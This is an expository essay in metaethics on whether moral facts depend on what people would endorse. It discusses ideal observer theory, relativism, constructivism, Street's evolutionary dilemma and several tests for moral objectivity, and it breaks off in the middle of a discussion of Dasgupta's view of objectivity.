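# Whether Moral Facts Depend on What People Would Endorse

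## What it means for moral facts to depend on endorsement

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims are about and what, if anything, makes them true. Many philosophers think that a sentence like "slavery is wrong" states a fact, but disagree about what kind of fact it is. Some hold that slavery is wrong whatever anyone thinks or feels about it. Others hold that it is wrong because someone disapproves of it, or would disapprove under better conditions. That someone might be an individual, a society, or an idealised judge who is impartial and knows more than any real person.

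In this debate, an attitude is a state of being for or against something, such as desiring, approving of, valuing or endorsing it. A moral fact is attitude-dependent if it holds because of what some actual or idealised person or group endorses, and attitude-independent if it holds regardless of what anyone endorses or would endorse.

Richard Joyce's *Moral Anti-Realism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the contrast with a diamond that is made of carbon and worth $1,000. If everyone believed the diamond was not carbon, they would be mistaken, but if everyone thought it was worth less, it would be worth less. The dispute is over whether wrongness is more like being carbon or having a price.

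Suppose most members of a society approve of slavery, and a reformer tells them it is wrong. If wrongness doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes, just as being carbon doesn't, she may well be right and nearly everyone around her mistaken. If it depends on her society's attitudes, as a price might, she is mistaken. In *Relativism*, a chapter on the view that morality varies between societies, Kagan argues that on this view the reformer's claim starts out false and becomes true only if she changes enough minds. Few people can accept that, and much of the work on attitude-dependent accounts is an attempt to avoid it without making moral facts independent of attitudes.

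### The general form

Most attitude-dependent accounts of wrongness fit one pattern:

> An act is wrong if and only if, and because, a specified judge would disapprove of it under specified conditions.

Philosophers specify the judge and the conditions differently. If the judge is the majority of the agent's own society, exactly as they are, then slavery is permissible among slaveholders. If the judge is each slaveholder as he would be with full information, the answer depends on how that information would affect what he endorses. In 1952, Roderick Firth proposed an "ideal observer", an imaginary being who knows all the non-moral facts and has no stake in the outcome. In *Contractarian Constructivism* (1995), Milo makes the judges a group of rational contractors, so that an act is wrong if and only if they would, under idealised conditions, choose a social order that prohibits it. The crudest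 version makes the judge "me, as I am now", so that "stealing is wrong" amounts to "I disapprove of stealing". People tend to attack this version in conversation, but according to Joyce no professional philosopher holds it.

In Firth's theory, moral facts depend on how an ideal observer *would* react, whether or not one exists. Firth called the theory objectivist because it allows an act to be wrong in a world that contains no ideal observers. Most later writers use a different test. Cuneo, in *Moral Stance-Independence*, counts a fact as stance-independent (roughly, attitude-independent) only if a full account of what makes it so need not mention attitudes, actual or hypothetical. By that test, Firth's moral facts are attitude-dependent even if no ideal observer exists.

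### Why "because" matters

The phrase "if and only if" means that two claims are either both true or both false, but it leaves open which explains the other. An appraiser who never errs would value the diamond at $1,000 if and only if it is worth $1,000. But her valuation does not make it worth that much. Its worth depends on what buyers will pay, and she values it at $1,000 because that is what it is worth.

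A flawless moral judge could detect wrongness as the appraiser detects the price. Suppose wrongness were as independent of human opinion as carbon is, and this judge detected it every time. An act would still be wrong if and only if she would disapprove of it. Someone who believes in attitude-independent moral facts can therefore accept the first half of the formula, and the whole dispute is about whether the act is wrong *because* she would disapprove of it. In the usual vocabulary, her disapproval *tracks* wrongness if it follows a fact that holds anyway, and *constitutes* wrongness if it makes the act wrong.

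Defenders of attitude-dependent accounts are explicit about which of these they mean. Kawall, in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (2006), says that acts are right because an ideal observer would have a favourable attitude towards them, so ideal observers do not merely detect a rightness that was already there. On Milo's account, likewise, the contractors' choice determines which moral principles are true, and before they agree there are no such truths to discover. Sobel (2017), in *How to be a Subjectivist*, puts the question in its oldest form, which goes back to Plato's *Euthyphro*, and asks whether things are valuable because people value them or people rightly value them because they are valuable.

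To say that an act is wrong because people disapprove of it is to say that disapproval makes the act wrong in the way that having the most votes makes a candidate the winner. This "because" is not causal. A crowd's hatred of a man can cause a wrong if it leads the crowd to attack him, but explaining that requires no special theory of morality.

We also cannot test for dependence just by asking whether wrongness would change if the attitudes changed. Berker, in *Quasi-Dependence* (2020), criticises philosophers who treat the two as the same, and the appraiser example supports his criticism. Since she never errs, the price would have been different if her verdict had been different, yet the price does not depend on her. There can also be dependence without any such change. If an ideal judge could not possibly have approved of slavery, there is no change in her attitudes to consider, yet her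 disapproval might be what makes slavery wrong.

The "because" also limits what the specified conditions may include. In *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Ben-Moshe notes that it would be circular to define the right conditions as those in which people reach the right moral answers. Requiring full information raises the same problem less obviously. If there were independent moral facts, a judge who knew everything would know those too, and she would disapprove of slavery because she knew it was wrong. Firth avoided this problem by making his observer omniscient only about the *non-ethical* facts.

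### Dependence that nobody disputes

Attitudes also affect what is right or wrong in ways that no realist wants to deny. If you have promised to water a neighbour's plants while she is away, it is wrong to leave them dry when she still wants them watered, but not when she has rung to say that she no longer cares. Joyce observes that the moral status of most acts depends somehow on mental states, such as the intention behind the act or the pain it causes, and that it is difficult to think of a serious moral theory on which this is not so. Classical utilitarians, for example, tell people to maximise happiness, which is a state of mind. If this kind of dependence were enough to make moral facts attitude-dependent, almost everyone would already agree that they are.

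The promise example is compatible with realism because the neighbour's wishes matter by way of a rule that you must keep your promises unless the person you made them to releases you. Her wish determines what the rule requires of you this week, but not whether the rule is binding. A realist can hold that it would bind you even if everyone thought promises didn't matter. On an attitude-dependent account, the rule itself holds because somebody endorses it or would endorse it.

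In Harvard's *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a seminar handout, Berker considers a harder case, preference utilitarianism, the theory that one ought to do whatever best satisfies people's preferences. On this theory, facts about attitudes ground facts about what you ought to do. But it is a further fact, and apparently itself a normative one, that preferences make acts obligatory. Whether the theory is compatible with realism depends on whether that further fact also rests on attitudes. This seems the right way to sort the cases, but it creates a problem for anyone who wants to ground everything normative in attitudes. They must now say that attitudes ground the wrongness of slavery, that attitudes also ground the fact that they do so, and so on without end. Berker adds that Bernard Williams and David Lewis would no longer count as antirealists, although Sharon Street, a prominent defender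 of attitude-dependent views, treats them as standard examples.

Elizabeth Tropman, whose 2018 proposal Joyce reports, counts a moral fact about an act as objective unless it depends only on someone's attitude to the act or on someone's belief or feeling about its moral status. Your duty to water your neighbour's plants does not depend only on her wish, because her wanting them watered would not have obliged you if you had promised nothing. The word "only" is harder to apply to Firth's theory. An ideal observer presumably disapproves of slavery because of what it does to people, so the suffering matters on his theory too. But it matters *through* the observer's reaction, whereas your promise matters alongside your neighbour's wish. Cuneo's definition avoids some of this trouble because he asks realists to defend only a range of stance-independent moral facts, so the duty to water the plants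 can still depend on the neighbour.

### Relative and constituted

The claim that attitudes make the moral facts is distinct from the claim that moral facts vary from one society to another, though the two are easily confused. Joyce separates them in *Moral Objectivity and Moral Relativism*, a supplement to his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. A person can accept both claims, reject both, or accept either one without the other.

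| | The same for everyone | Varies with the person or society |
|---|---|---|
| **Attitudes make the moral facts** | An act is wrong for all if Firth's ideal observer would disapprove of it | Each society's approval fixes what is right for its own members |
| **Something else makes them** | Slavery is wrong everywhere, whatever anyone would think of it | Duties differ by caste because that is simply how the universe is |

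Firth's place in the table surprises people because his theory makes moral facts attitude-dependent but not relative. Suppose that John and Jenny, who grew up in different countries, both say that stealing is wrong. On Firth's theory, the reaction of the same imaginary observer makes both statements true or both false, wherever the speakers come from. The caste example has the opposite combination, with moral facts that are relative but not attitude-dependent. This is also odd, but it is coherent, and ordinary facts supply plenty of parallels. John may be tall for a man and short for a professional basketball player, whatever anyone thinks. Kagan draws a parallel with diet, where there is a right answer for each person, but a person short of calcium should eat dairy products and a person who is lactose intolerant should avoid them.

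Kagan also points out that only some kinds of moral variation are in dispute. If you have made a promise and your brother has not, you have an obligation that he lacks. Believers in universal morality will agree, because the same principle applies to both of you in different circumstances. A relativist has to claim that the basic principles themselves differ.

Under Firth's theory, the slaveholding society's approval of slavery has no moral weight unless the ideal observer would share it. Under cultural relativism, that approval determines what is permissible for the society's members, and a neighboring society that condemns slavery is equally right about its own members.

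### The rival positions

Moral realism, in the narrow sense, is the view that there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. A realist who sides with the reformer thinks the reformer's neighbours are wrong about slavery much as people were once wrong about the shape of the earth.

Error theorists, the best known of whom is J. L. Mackie, agree that moral claims are attempts to state facts but think the attempts always fail. On their view, every claim that an act is wrong, good, or permissible is false, so the reformer and the slaveholders are equally mistaken. Expressivists think that people use moral claims to express attitudes, not to report them. On A. J. Ayer's early version, calling theft wrong is much like saying "theft!" in a tone of disapproval. An expressivist can condemn slavery as strongly as anyone, but in doing so she is not describing anybody's disapproval, including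 her own.

Defenders of attitude-dependent accounts disagree with all three. They think that some moral claims are true, that these claims report facts, and that attitudes make the facts what they are. Subjectivists appeal to the attitudes of an actual or idealised individual, though not all of them extend this view to morality. Sobel, for example, defends subjectivism about what is good for a person and what she has reason to do, but concedes that attitudes are not a plausible ground for moral truth. Moral relativists hold that moral claims are true only relative to a person, society or standpoint. In the version Kagan thinks most common, a moral code governs a society because its members accept it. Constructivists hold that what follows from a procedure of reasoning, or from a practical standpoint, determines the moral truths. In Milo's account, the procedure is an agreement among contractors.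 These labels overlap, since a subjectivist who appeals to a different person's attitudes for each agent will usually be a relativist too.

Philosophers disagree about whether constructivism is a kind of realism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), David Copp treats his version as realist and Sharon Street places hers on the antirealist side. Christine Korsgaard calls her own view "procedural realism", the view that moral questions have answers because there are correct procedures for reaching them. She contrasts it with "substantive realism", which holds that the procedures are correct because they track independently existing facts.

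Much of this disagreement comes from two uses of the word "realism", which LeBar, in *Response-Dependent Realism*, calls modest and robust. In the modest use, a view is realist if it holds that moral judgements can be true or false. Sayre-McCord, in *Realism Moral* (2014), uses the word widely enough to include Firth's theory, and Kagan suggests that even the relativist is a realist of a sort, since she believes in facts about what people ought to do. Neither use is mistaken, but only the robust one distinguishes Firth from his opponents, who disagree with him about what makes slavery wrong.

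### What an account has to settle

To explain the wrongness of slavery by people's attitudes, one must first decide whose attitudes count. Appealing to "the members of the society" doesn't settle this, because it leaves open who the members are. Ben-Moshe remarks that in a slaveholding society "all concerned" might include only other slaveholders, because the prevailing norms do not treat slaves as relevant parties, or even as people. If the enslaved are counted, there may be no majority in favour of slavery.

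One must also choose which of a person's attitudes count as endorsement. A slaveholder may believe that slavery is permissible, feel sick at an auction, and want most of all to keep his estate. Kagan mentions two candidates, believing a code's principles and approving of acts that conform to it, and leaves the matter open. Sobel, writing about reasons and well-being, favors states such as liking and wanting over beliefs about value, since he finds it hard to believe that thinking something valuable makes it so.

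Few philosophers who hold that moral facts depend on endorsement rely on people's actual attitudes. They ask what slaveholders, for example, would approve of if they knew more, reasoned better, or had nothing to gain. Different corrections may well give different verdicts, so the corrections need a justification. A slaveholder can fairly ask why the reactions of a well-informed and impartial stranger should make his conduct wrong. If the answer is that the stranger sees more clearly what is wrong with slavery, then she is recognizing a wrong that does not depend on her reactions.

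## Why someone would think moral facts must depend on attitudes

A realist would tell the slaveholder that slavery was already wrong and that the stranger noticed this. Philosophers who reject this answer usually think that moral facts independent of people's attitudes could not give people reasons to act, or that nobody could know about them. Much of the debate concerns normative reasons, which are considerations that count in favour of doing something whether or not they motivate anyone. This debate bears on morality because most people assume that if an act is wrong, there is a reason not to do it.

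### Motivation

Bernard Williams argued that a person's reasons have to connect with what he already cares about. Applied to morality, his view gives this argument:

1. A person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead him to it from what he already cares about.
2. What he cares about is a matter of his attitudes, so his reasons depend on his attitudes.
3. If an act is wrong for him, he has a reason not to do it.
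4. So whether an act is wrong for him depends on his attitudes.

Sound deliberation can correct a person's desires. *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View* (Jurjako 2026) retells Williams's example of someone who wants a gin and tonic and doesn't know the bartender has given her petrol. She wants to drink what she was given, but she has no reason to, because she would lose the desire if she knew what it was. The first premise is attractive because a reason should be something a person could act on. If no amount of clear thinking could bring a slaveholder to free anyone, telling him he has a reason to do so can look like a disguised wish that he would.

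Realists reply that people can have reasons to do things they have no motive to do. A slaveholder might know every fact about the lives of the people he owns, reason without error, and care only about his estate. By the first premise, he may have no reason to free them, and many people will find that harder to believe than the premise. Realists can also ask what counts as "sound" deliberation. If it includes responding to whatever reasons there are, a realist can accept the premise, because a man who sees others suffer and gives their suffering no weight is deliberating badly. If it includes only getting the facts right and working out how to get what one wants, the premise assumes that nobody's ultimate aims can be mistaken, which realists deny.

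Jurjako, who is sympathetic to Williams's view, thinks that people's standards of good reasoning can't always be sharply separated from their motives. That would rule out the realist's reading of "sound", but he bases this claim on a general commitment to naturalism, so the argument would then depend on naturalism.

One can also accept the first two premises and reject the third. Williams himself was willing to call a man who mistreated his wife selfish and brutal while denying that he had any reason to treat her better. Anyone who thinks that conduct can likewise be wrong even if the person has no reason to act differently can agree with Williams about reasons and still hold that the man's conduct is wrong whatever anyone's attitudes are.

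### Authority

Suppose that deceiving people is wrong whatever anyone thinks. Christine Korsgaard asks why that fact should bind anybody. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, she isn't asking what would cause a person to obey it. People can step back from any demand and question its authority, and in her view realists respond by merely asserting that the authority exists. Her argument runs roughly like this:

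1. Moral requirements bind everyone, including people who don't care about them.
2. If moral facts held independently of practical reasoning, nothing about them would explain why they bind us.
3. So moral facts do not hold independently of practical reasoning.

Kant made a similar argument against Leibniz and Christian Wolff. He thought that if reason only perceives moral truths that exist independently of it, those truths can guide only people who want to live by what reason perceives, and they don't bind anyone else.

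A realist can answer that Korsgaard's question misunderstands what a reason is. Someone who sees that a lie would ruin another person, and that this is a conclusive reason not to tell it, already knows why he shouldn't tell it. If he still wants a reason to do what he has conclusive reason to do, he is asking for something no theory could supply.

Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, thinks that knowing what we ought to do leaves open the question of what to do. Suppose we ought to kill one person to save five, but by a different standard, "ought-twin", we ought-twin not to. Someone who knows what both standards require still has to decide which to follow. Learning that she ought to follow the first doesn't help, because she ought-twin to follow the second. A realist may insist that knowing what one ought to do just is settling what to do. Clarke-Doane replies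 that if settling is a factual relation, it has a twin too, and if it is a commitment, then the deliberation was ended by a commitment rather than a fact.

Clarke-Doane says that on every theory on which moral claims state facts, someone could know the moral facts and still ask what to do. Even if he is right, this is no argument for making moral facts depend on attitudes, because theories that do so face the same problem. A slaveholder could learn that Firth's ideal observer disapproves of slavery and still ask why he should follow her and not some other imaginary judge who approves. Clarke-Doane exempts only non-cognitivists, such as expressivists, who treat deciding what one ought to do as a way of deciding what to do. Korsgaard answers that moral requirements bind agents because their own reason imposes them, but that claim needs a separate argument.

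### Evolution and moral knowledge

The best-known recent argument against realism is about how anyone could know attitude-independent moral truths. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, directs it at realism about value in general, morality included:

1. Natural selection has greatly influenced what human beings value.
2. If that influence had nothing to do with independent truths about value, our values could be mostly right only by an enormous coincidence.
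3. If selection instead favoured ancestors who grasped those truths, realism relies on a poor scientific hypothesis.
4. So a realist must accept either that our values are probably mostly mistaken or that poor hypothesis.

In support of the first premise, Street observes that people across cultures tend to think that they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should help those who have helped them. Creatures that valued the reverse would endanger themselves and attack their young, so they would leave fewer descendants. She thinks that natural selection worked on simpler tendencies, of a kind we seem to share with chimpanzees, and that people's considered judgements grew out of these tendencies. On her view, nobody inherits a judgement such as "repay kindness" directly. If we had evolved like lions, whose males often kill cubs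 that aren't their own, we would probably judge infanticide differently.

To explain the second premise, she imagines someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. He might land there, but only by luck. She thinks careful reflection can't steer our values toward the moral facts, because we can only test some values against others, and selection has influenced them all.

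For the third premise, Street compares two explanations of why people think they should repay help. On the *tracking account*, they think so because it is true, and recognising such truths helped our ancestors to reproduce. Derek Parfit, a leading realist, suggested that humans may have evolved to respond to reasons as cheetahs evolved to run fast. On the *adaptive link account*, which Street prefers, the thought that one should repay help works like the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot surface. It led our ancestors to respond to their circumstances in ways that left them more descendants, and it would have done so whether or not it was true. This account needs no independent truths, and it doesn't have to explain how perceiving them would have helped anyone to reproduce.

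Some philosophers defend tracking directly. Artiga (2015) argues in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* that the three main objections to it fail. Berker (2014) finds a gap in Street's alternative in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?* If judgements about reasons helped our ancestors only by motivating them, selection could have supplied the motives more efficiently without the judgements.

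A more popular reply is that beliefs can match facts without either causing the other. In Berker's example, a friend tells you that she intends to stay home sick tomorrow. You believe her, and the next day she stays home. Her intention explains both your belief and her staying home, though neither of those caused the other.

Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, offers realists an explanation of this kind, which he calls a pre-established harmony. Selection favours creatures that value what helps them survive. Survival, or something closely connected with it, is good. Selection therefore tends to produce creatures whose values are roughly right, even though no truth about value ever caused anyone to believe it.

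Street objects that such replies assume what is in question. To explain why our evolved values match the independent truths, Enoch relies on one of those values, that survival is good. Lenman (2014) makes the same objection in *Deliberation, Schmeliberation*. Enoch says it is hard to deny that survival is good, but creatures that evolved as we did would find this hard to deny even if it were false.

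Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, tries to avoid the problem by considering both what follows if pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad, and what follows if this is false. If it is true, selection pushed us towards the truth, and the realist can say so. If it is false, selection pushed us away from it, and the realist should accept that many of our values are mistaken. Either way, he argues, the dilemma adds nothing to the worries realists already had about moral knowledge.

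Whether Enoch's assumption is a fault depends on what Street may fairly demand. If a realist may not use any value judgement, no reply could succeed, just as we can't show that our eyes are reliable without using our senses. Berker says that this is just the old problem of how to justify a basic faculty without relying on it, and that evolution adds little to it.

Street thinks the cases differ. Creatures that failed to detect predators tended to get eaten, which explains why *accurate* perception helped creatures survive, even though we learned about predators by perceiving them. Nothing comparable explains why accurate beliefs about value would have helped, since on the adaptive link account people would value survival whatever was really good. The difference seems real, and Enoch's reply doesn't remove it. He shows that realism can be combined with evolution and moral knowledge, but only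 for someone who already trusts some of her values.

Realists often appeal to pain, which seems bad whatever anyone thinks of it. Street asks what they mean by pain. If they mean a certain sensation, whether or not the person minds it, then pain doesn't always seem bad. Street describes a patient with a broken leg who, because of a drug, has come to enjoy the sensation. It seems wrong to say that the sensation itself gives him a reason to end it. If realists instead mean a sensation that the person takes as a reason to make it stop, its badness depends on an attitude. But a realist can accept that, just as she can accept that your neighbour's wishes affect what you owe him, so long as the principle that makes pain matter doesn't itself depend on anyone's attitudes.

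### Naturalism

Naturalists want an account of morality that fits the world the sciences describe. Jurjako argues that naturalists should prefer to ground reasons in what people care about, and he begins from a puzzle that he draws from Korsgaard:

1. On Parfit's kind of realism, truths about reasons are necessary and independent of us, like truths of mathematics.
2. Yet they tell particular creatures, whose needs and histories could have been different, what to do and how much each consideration weighs.
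3. It would be puzzling if truths that owe nothing to those creatures suited their problems so well.
4. If people's concerns give them their reasons, the fit is unsurprising.

Sun (2026), in *Why Endorse Response-Dependent Theories?*, sympathises with Jurjako's conclusion but doesn't find the fit mysterious. Sun has a reason to call his mother when she is looking forward to it, but not when she is napping. A realist can accept this too, because it is necessarily true that a person *in such circumstances* has a reason to call, but contingent whether anyone is in them. Similarly, two apples and two more necessarily make four, but arithmetic doesn't determine how many apples are in the bowl.

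Jurjako (2026) responds by asking why those circumstances give Sun a reason. He thinks the natural explanation is that Sun cares about his mother. If Jurjako's own mother had always treated him badly, he might have a reason not to call, or even to call during her nap. A realist could add caring to the list of relevant circumstances, but Jurjako would then ask why caring gives anyone a reason. He expects the realist to end up appealing to some basic necessary truth, and he finds it odd that such truths match what we already care about so closely.

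Sun worries that the subjectivist's explanation stops just as abruptly, with the claim that caring gives people reasons. Jurjako replies that he claims only that some normative facts begin with us, and that we would have had different reasons if we had been different. He doesn't claim to have found a necessary truth. But a realist who counts caring among the circumstances can also say that different people would have had different reasons. The remaining puzzle is why independent truths match human concerns so suspiciously well, which is the same coincidence Street describes, and Jurjako's version of it is no stronger than hers.

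Naturalism is compatible with realism. Copp (2012), in *Varieties of Moral Naturalism*, classifies moral naturalism, the view that moral facts are natural facts, as a kind of realism. Sun gives an example in which wrongness is the property of causing unnecessary harm. When someone sees a man torture a baby and judges it wrong, the harm helps explain the judgement and doesn't depend on what any onlooker thinks. So a naturalist can't dismiss attitude-independent moral facts by claiming that they explain nothing.

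Jurjako answers that the evolutionary explanation of such judgements is about human feelings, thought and relationships, so any facts we identify with moral truths will probably depend on us. But an explanation of why people condemn torture has to mention the harm as well as their sensitivity to it. Sun points out that we couldn't see without evolved eyes, but what we see still doesn't depend on us. Street gives a better answer by asking how anyone knows that wrongness consists in causing unnecessary harm, since evolution influenced that judgement too.

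### If realism is false

Even if one of these arguments succeeds and there are no attitude-independent moral facts, it doesn't follow that attitudes make slavery wrong. Perhaps nothing is wrong, as error theorists think, or perhaps people who call slavery wrong are not reporting a fact, as expressivists think. Berker points out that Street dismisses scepticism about value as implausible without arguing against it, so her dilemma supports only the conclusion that either realism is false or we know little about what is valuable. Street's definition of antirealism also covers nihilists, who believe there are no normative facts.

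The claim that moral facts must depend on attitudes is therefore too strong. Its defender also has to show that some moral claims state facts and are true. The obvious evidence is our confidence that slavery is wrong. But most people who are confident of that also think slavery would be wrong even if everyone approved of it. If their confidence counts against error theory, it seems to count in favour of realism too.

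One response is to keep the first conviction and revise the second. Sun asks why we should bother revising it. He suspects we have the concept of a moral reason because we want to say that some things matter whatever anyone cares about. If nothing matters in that way, we could give up the concept. Jurjako expects moral practice to survive the discovery that nothing does, because rules about how to treat one another are useful to social creatures, though he calls this a hunch and knows of no studies that test it. He also concedes that revising our idea of reasons might lead to nihilism. The usefulness of moral talk can't rule that out, since an error theorist could think moral claims are false and still recommend making them because they are useful.

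Jurjako also responds that there may be little to revise. In some surveys, people say that both sides of a moral disagreement could be correct, which suggests to him that they don't firmly believe in independent moral facts. Sun replies that respondents may only mean that an act can be permissible in one situation and not in another, which every realist accepts.

Expressivists can accept nearly everything that Street and Jurjako say about where our values come from. Enoch argues that when we deliberate, for example about whether to become a lawyer or a philosopher, we feel that we are looking for a right answer, and so commit ourselves to independent truths about reasons. Lenman thinks that our own concerns provide all the standards we need. In his example, a man turns on the radio to hear Bach's Mass in B minor because he loves it, has nothing more pressing to do, and thinks such music belongs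 in a good life. The man can test each desire against thousands of others, so his choice isn't arbitrary. Lenman thinks that claims about reasons express desires. If they reported desires, they would be "all about me". Someone who prefers the view that moral facts depend on attitudes to Lenman's view needs an argument about what moral claims mean, which the case against realism doesn't provide.

### Whether dependence solves the evolutionary problem

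Street says that antirealists have no coincidence to explain between our attitudes and the truths about value. Natural selection, along with much else, gave us our attitudes, and the truths about value depend on those attitudes. In her words, "valuing was (and still is) prior to value". On this view, breaking a bone is bad because we take it to be bad and still do when we examine that judgement in light of our other values.

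Berker argues that this works for only a small part of what we believe. On Street's own version of antirealism, each person's attitudes determine that person's reasons. If I think I have a reason to do something, and nothing I care about more deeply conflicts with it, my thinking so helps to make it true. But my thinking that a slaveholder has a reason to free his slaves doesn't help to make that true, because it depends on *his* attitudes. Street could say that evolution gave us both similar values. Berker replies that people disagree too much for this to be convincing, and that it wouldn't help with judgements about creatures that had evolved differently.

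Berker also argues that Street's objection to Enoch applies to her own view. She says Enoch may not assume that survival is good, but evolution could also have influenced her judgement that attitudes determine what is good. Street answers that her reasoning doesn't depend on our values, because an alien with entirely different values could follow it to the same conclusion. Berker doubts this, because she relies on intuitions about what makes a good explanation and about when pain gives people reasons. Enoch needs standards of good explanation too, so those don't favour either side. But an alien might well disagree with her about the patient who enjoys the feeling of his broken leg.

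Idealisation makes moral knowledge harder to explain. If moral truth were simply what a society now approves of, its members could discover it by asking one another, but slaveholding societies would then be right about slavery. Firth's ideal observer can condemn them, but she is hypothetical, so we have to predict her reactions using sympathies that evolved for other purposes. Studying how knowledge and impartiality change what people approve of may help. But Berker argues that moral knowledge is possible if we know what moral facts depend on and can investigate it, whether or not it is an attitude. For example, a realist who thinks that wrongness consists in causing unnecessary harm can investigate which actions cause it.

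## What an account must deliver to count as objective

Realists often complain that attitude-dependent accounts can't make morality objective, yet Firth called his own theory objectivist. Both can be partly right, because people want several things from an objective morality, and an account may provide only some of them. Five demands come up repeatedly, and an account can be tested against each.

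### The five tests

If slavery is objectively wrong, a slaveholder who sincerely thinks it permissible is mistaken. An account passes the *error test* if it allows for such mistakes. Nearly every account allows for them in somebody, so it matters who can be wrong. If a society's approval fixes what is right for its members, one member can misjudge what the society approves of, but the society as a whole can't be wrong about slavery. On Firth's ideal observer theory, whole societies can be wrong but the ideal observer can't, while a realist can say that even the ideal observer might be wrong.

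An account passes the *sameness test* if, on that account, the same moral truths hold for everybody, so that a slaveholder and an abolitionist who disagree about the same plantation can't both be right. Cultural relativism fails because both can be right if they belong to different societies. Firth's theory passes if all ideal observers would react to slavery in the same way.

To apply the *stability test*, we ask whether slavery would still be wrong if everyone came to approve of it tomorrow. Enoch, in *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)*, compares two facts. Top hats would no longer be out of fashion if we all wore them and thought they were cool, but smoking would still cause cancer even if we all thought it was harmless. Enoch thinks the wrongness of discriminating against women is like the smoking case. On Firth's theory, slavery would also still be wrong, because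 a change in our attitudes wouldn't affect how an ideal observer would react.

The *priority test*, which requires that wrongness come before disapproval, is harder for Firth because every attitude-dependent account fails it. Enoch requires both priority and stability. He likens people who think about morality to scientists, who discover the laws of nature, rather than to legislators, who make laws.

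Finally, an account passes the *authority test* if the wrongness of slavery gives even a slaveholder who cares only about his estate a reason to free the people he owns. Korsgaard makes this demand central to her case against realism, while Williams was willing to drop it.

### Independence or invariance

For realists such as Russ Shafer-Landau and Enoch, a moral truth is objective if it is attitude-independent. In *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, Hopster (2017) offers a different standard, *standpoint-invariance*, to people who think that attitudes make the moral facts. He builds on Street's constructivism, on which a person's reasons follow from her standpoint together with the non-moral facts. Her standpoint is the whole set of her values and judgements about reasons. A moral judgement is standpoint-invariant if it follows from every standpoint.

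In Hopster's example, Laura is about to order bluefin tuna. She thinks people shouldn't eat endangered species, but she doesn't know that bluefin tuna is one. Her own values give her a reason not to order it, and she is mistaken if she thinks otherwise. Louis, a conservationist, believes that every human being has such a reason. If he is right, the reason would follow from what any person values once their factual errors and inconsistencies were corrected. It would be the same for everyone and still depend on each person's attitudes.

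The two standards do differently on the five tests:

| Test | If the wrongness of slavery is attitude-independent | If it is standpoint-invariant |
|---|---|---|
| **Error** | Passes: anyone can be wrong, even an ideal judge | Passes for anyone who misjudges what follows from their own values |
| **Sameness** | Doesn't follow: moral facts could vary by caste, whatever anyone thinks | Passes for everyone whose standpoint counts |
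| **Stability** | Passes | Passes if the judgement follows from all possible standpoints, and not just from those people now have |
| **Priority** | Passes, in that disapproval doesn't make slavery wrong | Fails |
| **Authority** | Doesn't follow: Korsgaard can still ask why the fact binds anyone | Passes, because each person's own values supply the reason |

Attitude-independence implies less than its defenders sometimes suggest. Most realists also believe that moral truths are the same for everyone and give everyone reasons, but neither claim follows from attitude-independence, so each needs a separate argument.

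Standpoint-invariance has a different weakness. Perhaps few moral truths meet the standard. Hopster concedes that a perfectly coherent and well-informed person could have values that don't imply that torture is wrong. He suggests that in the most extreme cases we shouldn't regard such a person as a moral agent. But this preserves invariance by shrinking the group that has to agree. If we exclude a coherent slaveholder because his values permit slavery, it becomes too easy to say that everyone left has a reason to oppose it. Hopster's better answer is that objectivity comes in degrees. The more diverse the standpoints from which a judgement follows, the more objective it is, and a judgement that follows from nearly all standpoints is objective enough for most purposes.

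His treatment of authority is less convincing. He says that someone who takes a moral judgement to be objective commits herself to bringing others to accept it, so Louis has to change Laura's beliefs and attitudes until she sees that she has a reason not to order tuna. But changing her beliefs is very different from changing her attitudes. Louis can tell her that the species is endangered, which shows her a reason she already had, given her values. Changing her values would instead give her new reasons, and a good advertiser working for the restaurant could use the same method to give her a reason to order the tuna.

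### Whether realism requires objectivity

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* describes a modest sense of "realism", in which a realist need only think that moral claims purport to report facts and that some are true. Gonzalez-Cabrera (2025) argues in *Beyond minimalism* that this isn't enough, and his argument depends on a distinction between two forms of relativism.

On *indexical* relativism, "slavery is permissible" means something like "our code permits slavery". A slaveholder and a foreign abolitionist are then talking about different codes, so they don't contradict each other. On *assessment-sensitive* relativism, they are arguing about a single claim, which is true as assessed from the slaveholder's context and false as assessed from the abolitionist's. John MacFarlane has defended a view of this kind about claims of taste, such as "asparagus is tasty".

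Assessment-sensitive relativists believe that moral claims can be true and that some are. To decide whether this makes them realists, we need to know whether truth relative to an assessor is the kind of truth realists have in mind. If it isn't, because realists mean that moral claims are *straightforwardly* true, then objectivity was already part of the definition of realism. If we leave the matter open, we can't tell from the definition whether these relativists are realists. Gonzalez-Cabrera concludes that realism must require objectivity.

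This is a good reason to add sameness to the definition, but not yet a reason to add priority. On Firth's theory, a moral claim has the same truth value whoever assesses it, so he would still count as a realist under a definition that excludes assessment-sensitive relativists.

### Objectivity as a normative notion

So far, an objective truth has been one that doesn't depend on us. Dasgupta (2025), in *Objectivity as a Normative Notion (Twice Over)*, thinks that full objectivity takes more, and his main example is the offside rule in football. Roughly, a striker is offside if she is closer to the opponents' goal than the second-last opponent when a teammate passes to her. This depends on where the players are standing, not on anyone's opinion. But people invented the category. The rules of 1866 used the third-last opponent instead, and nothing about the world makes the modern rule the correct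 one, which we use because we enjoy the resulting game.

A judgement can therefore reflect us in its concepts even when its truth doesn't depend on us. Perhaps "electron" is a category that the world contains anyway, whereas "offside" suits people who like football. Dasgupta thinks a judgement is fully objective only if its concepts, as well as its truth, are independent of us. He then argues that this brings in normativity:

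1. A concept is objectively the right one to use only if it is right independently of us.
2. Metaphysicians may discover that some concepts pick out a special class of "natural" properties, but it is a further, normative claim that we ought to think in terms of those properties.
3. A community with different concepts could have its own standard, "gright", which favours its concepts just as "right" favours ours.
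4. So our concepts can be right independently of us only if some basic normative fact, which nothing else explains, favours our standard over theirs.

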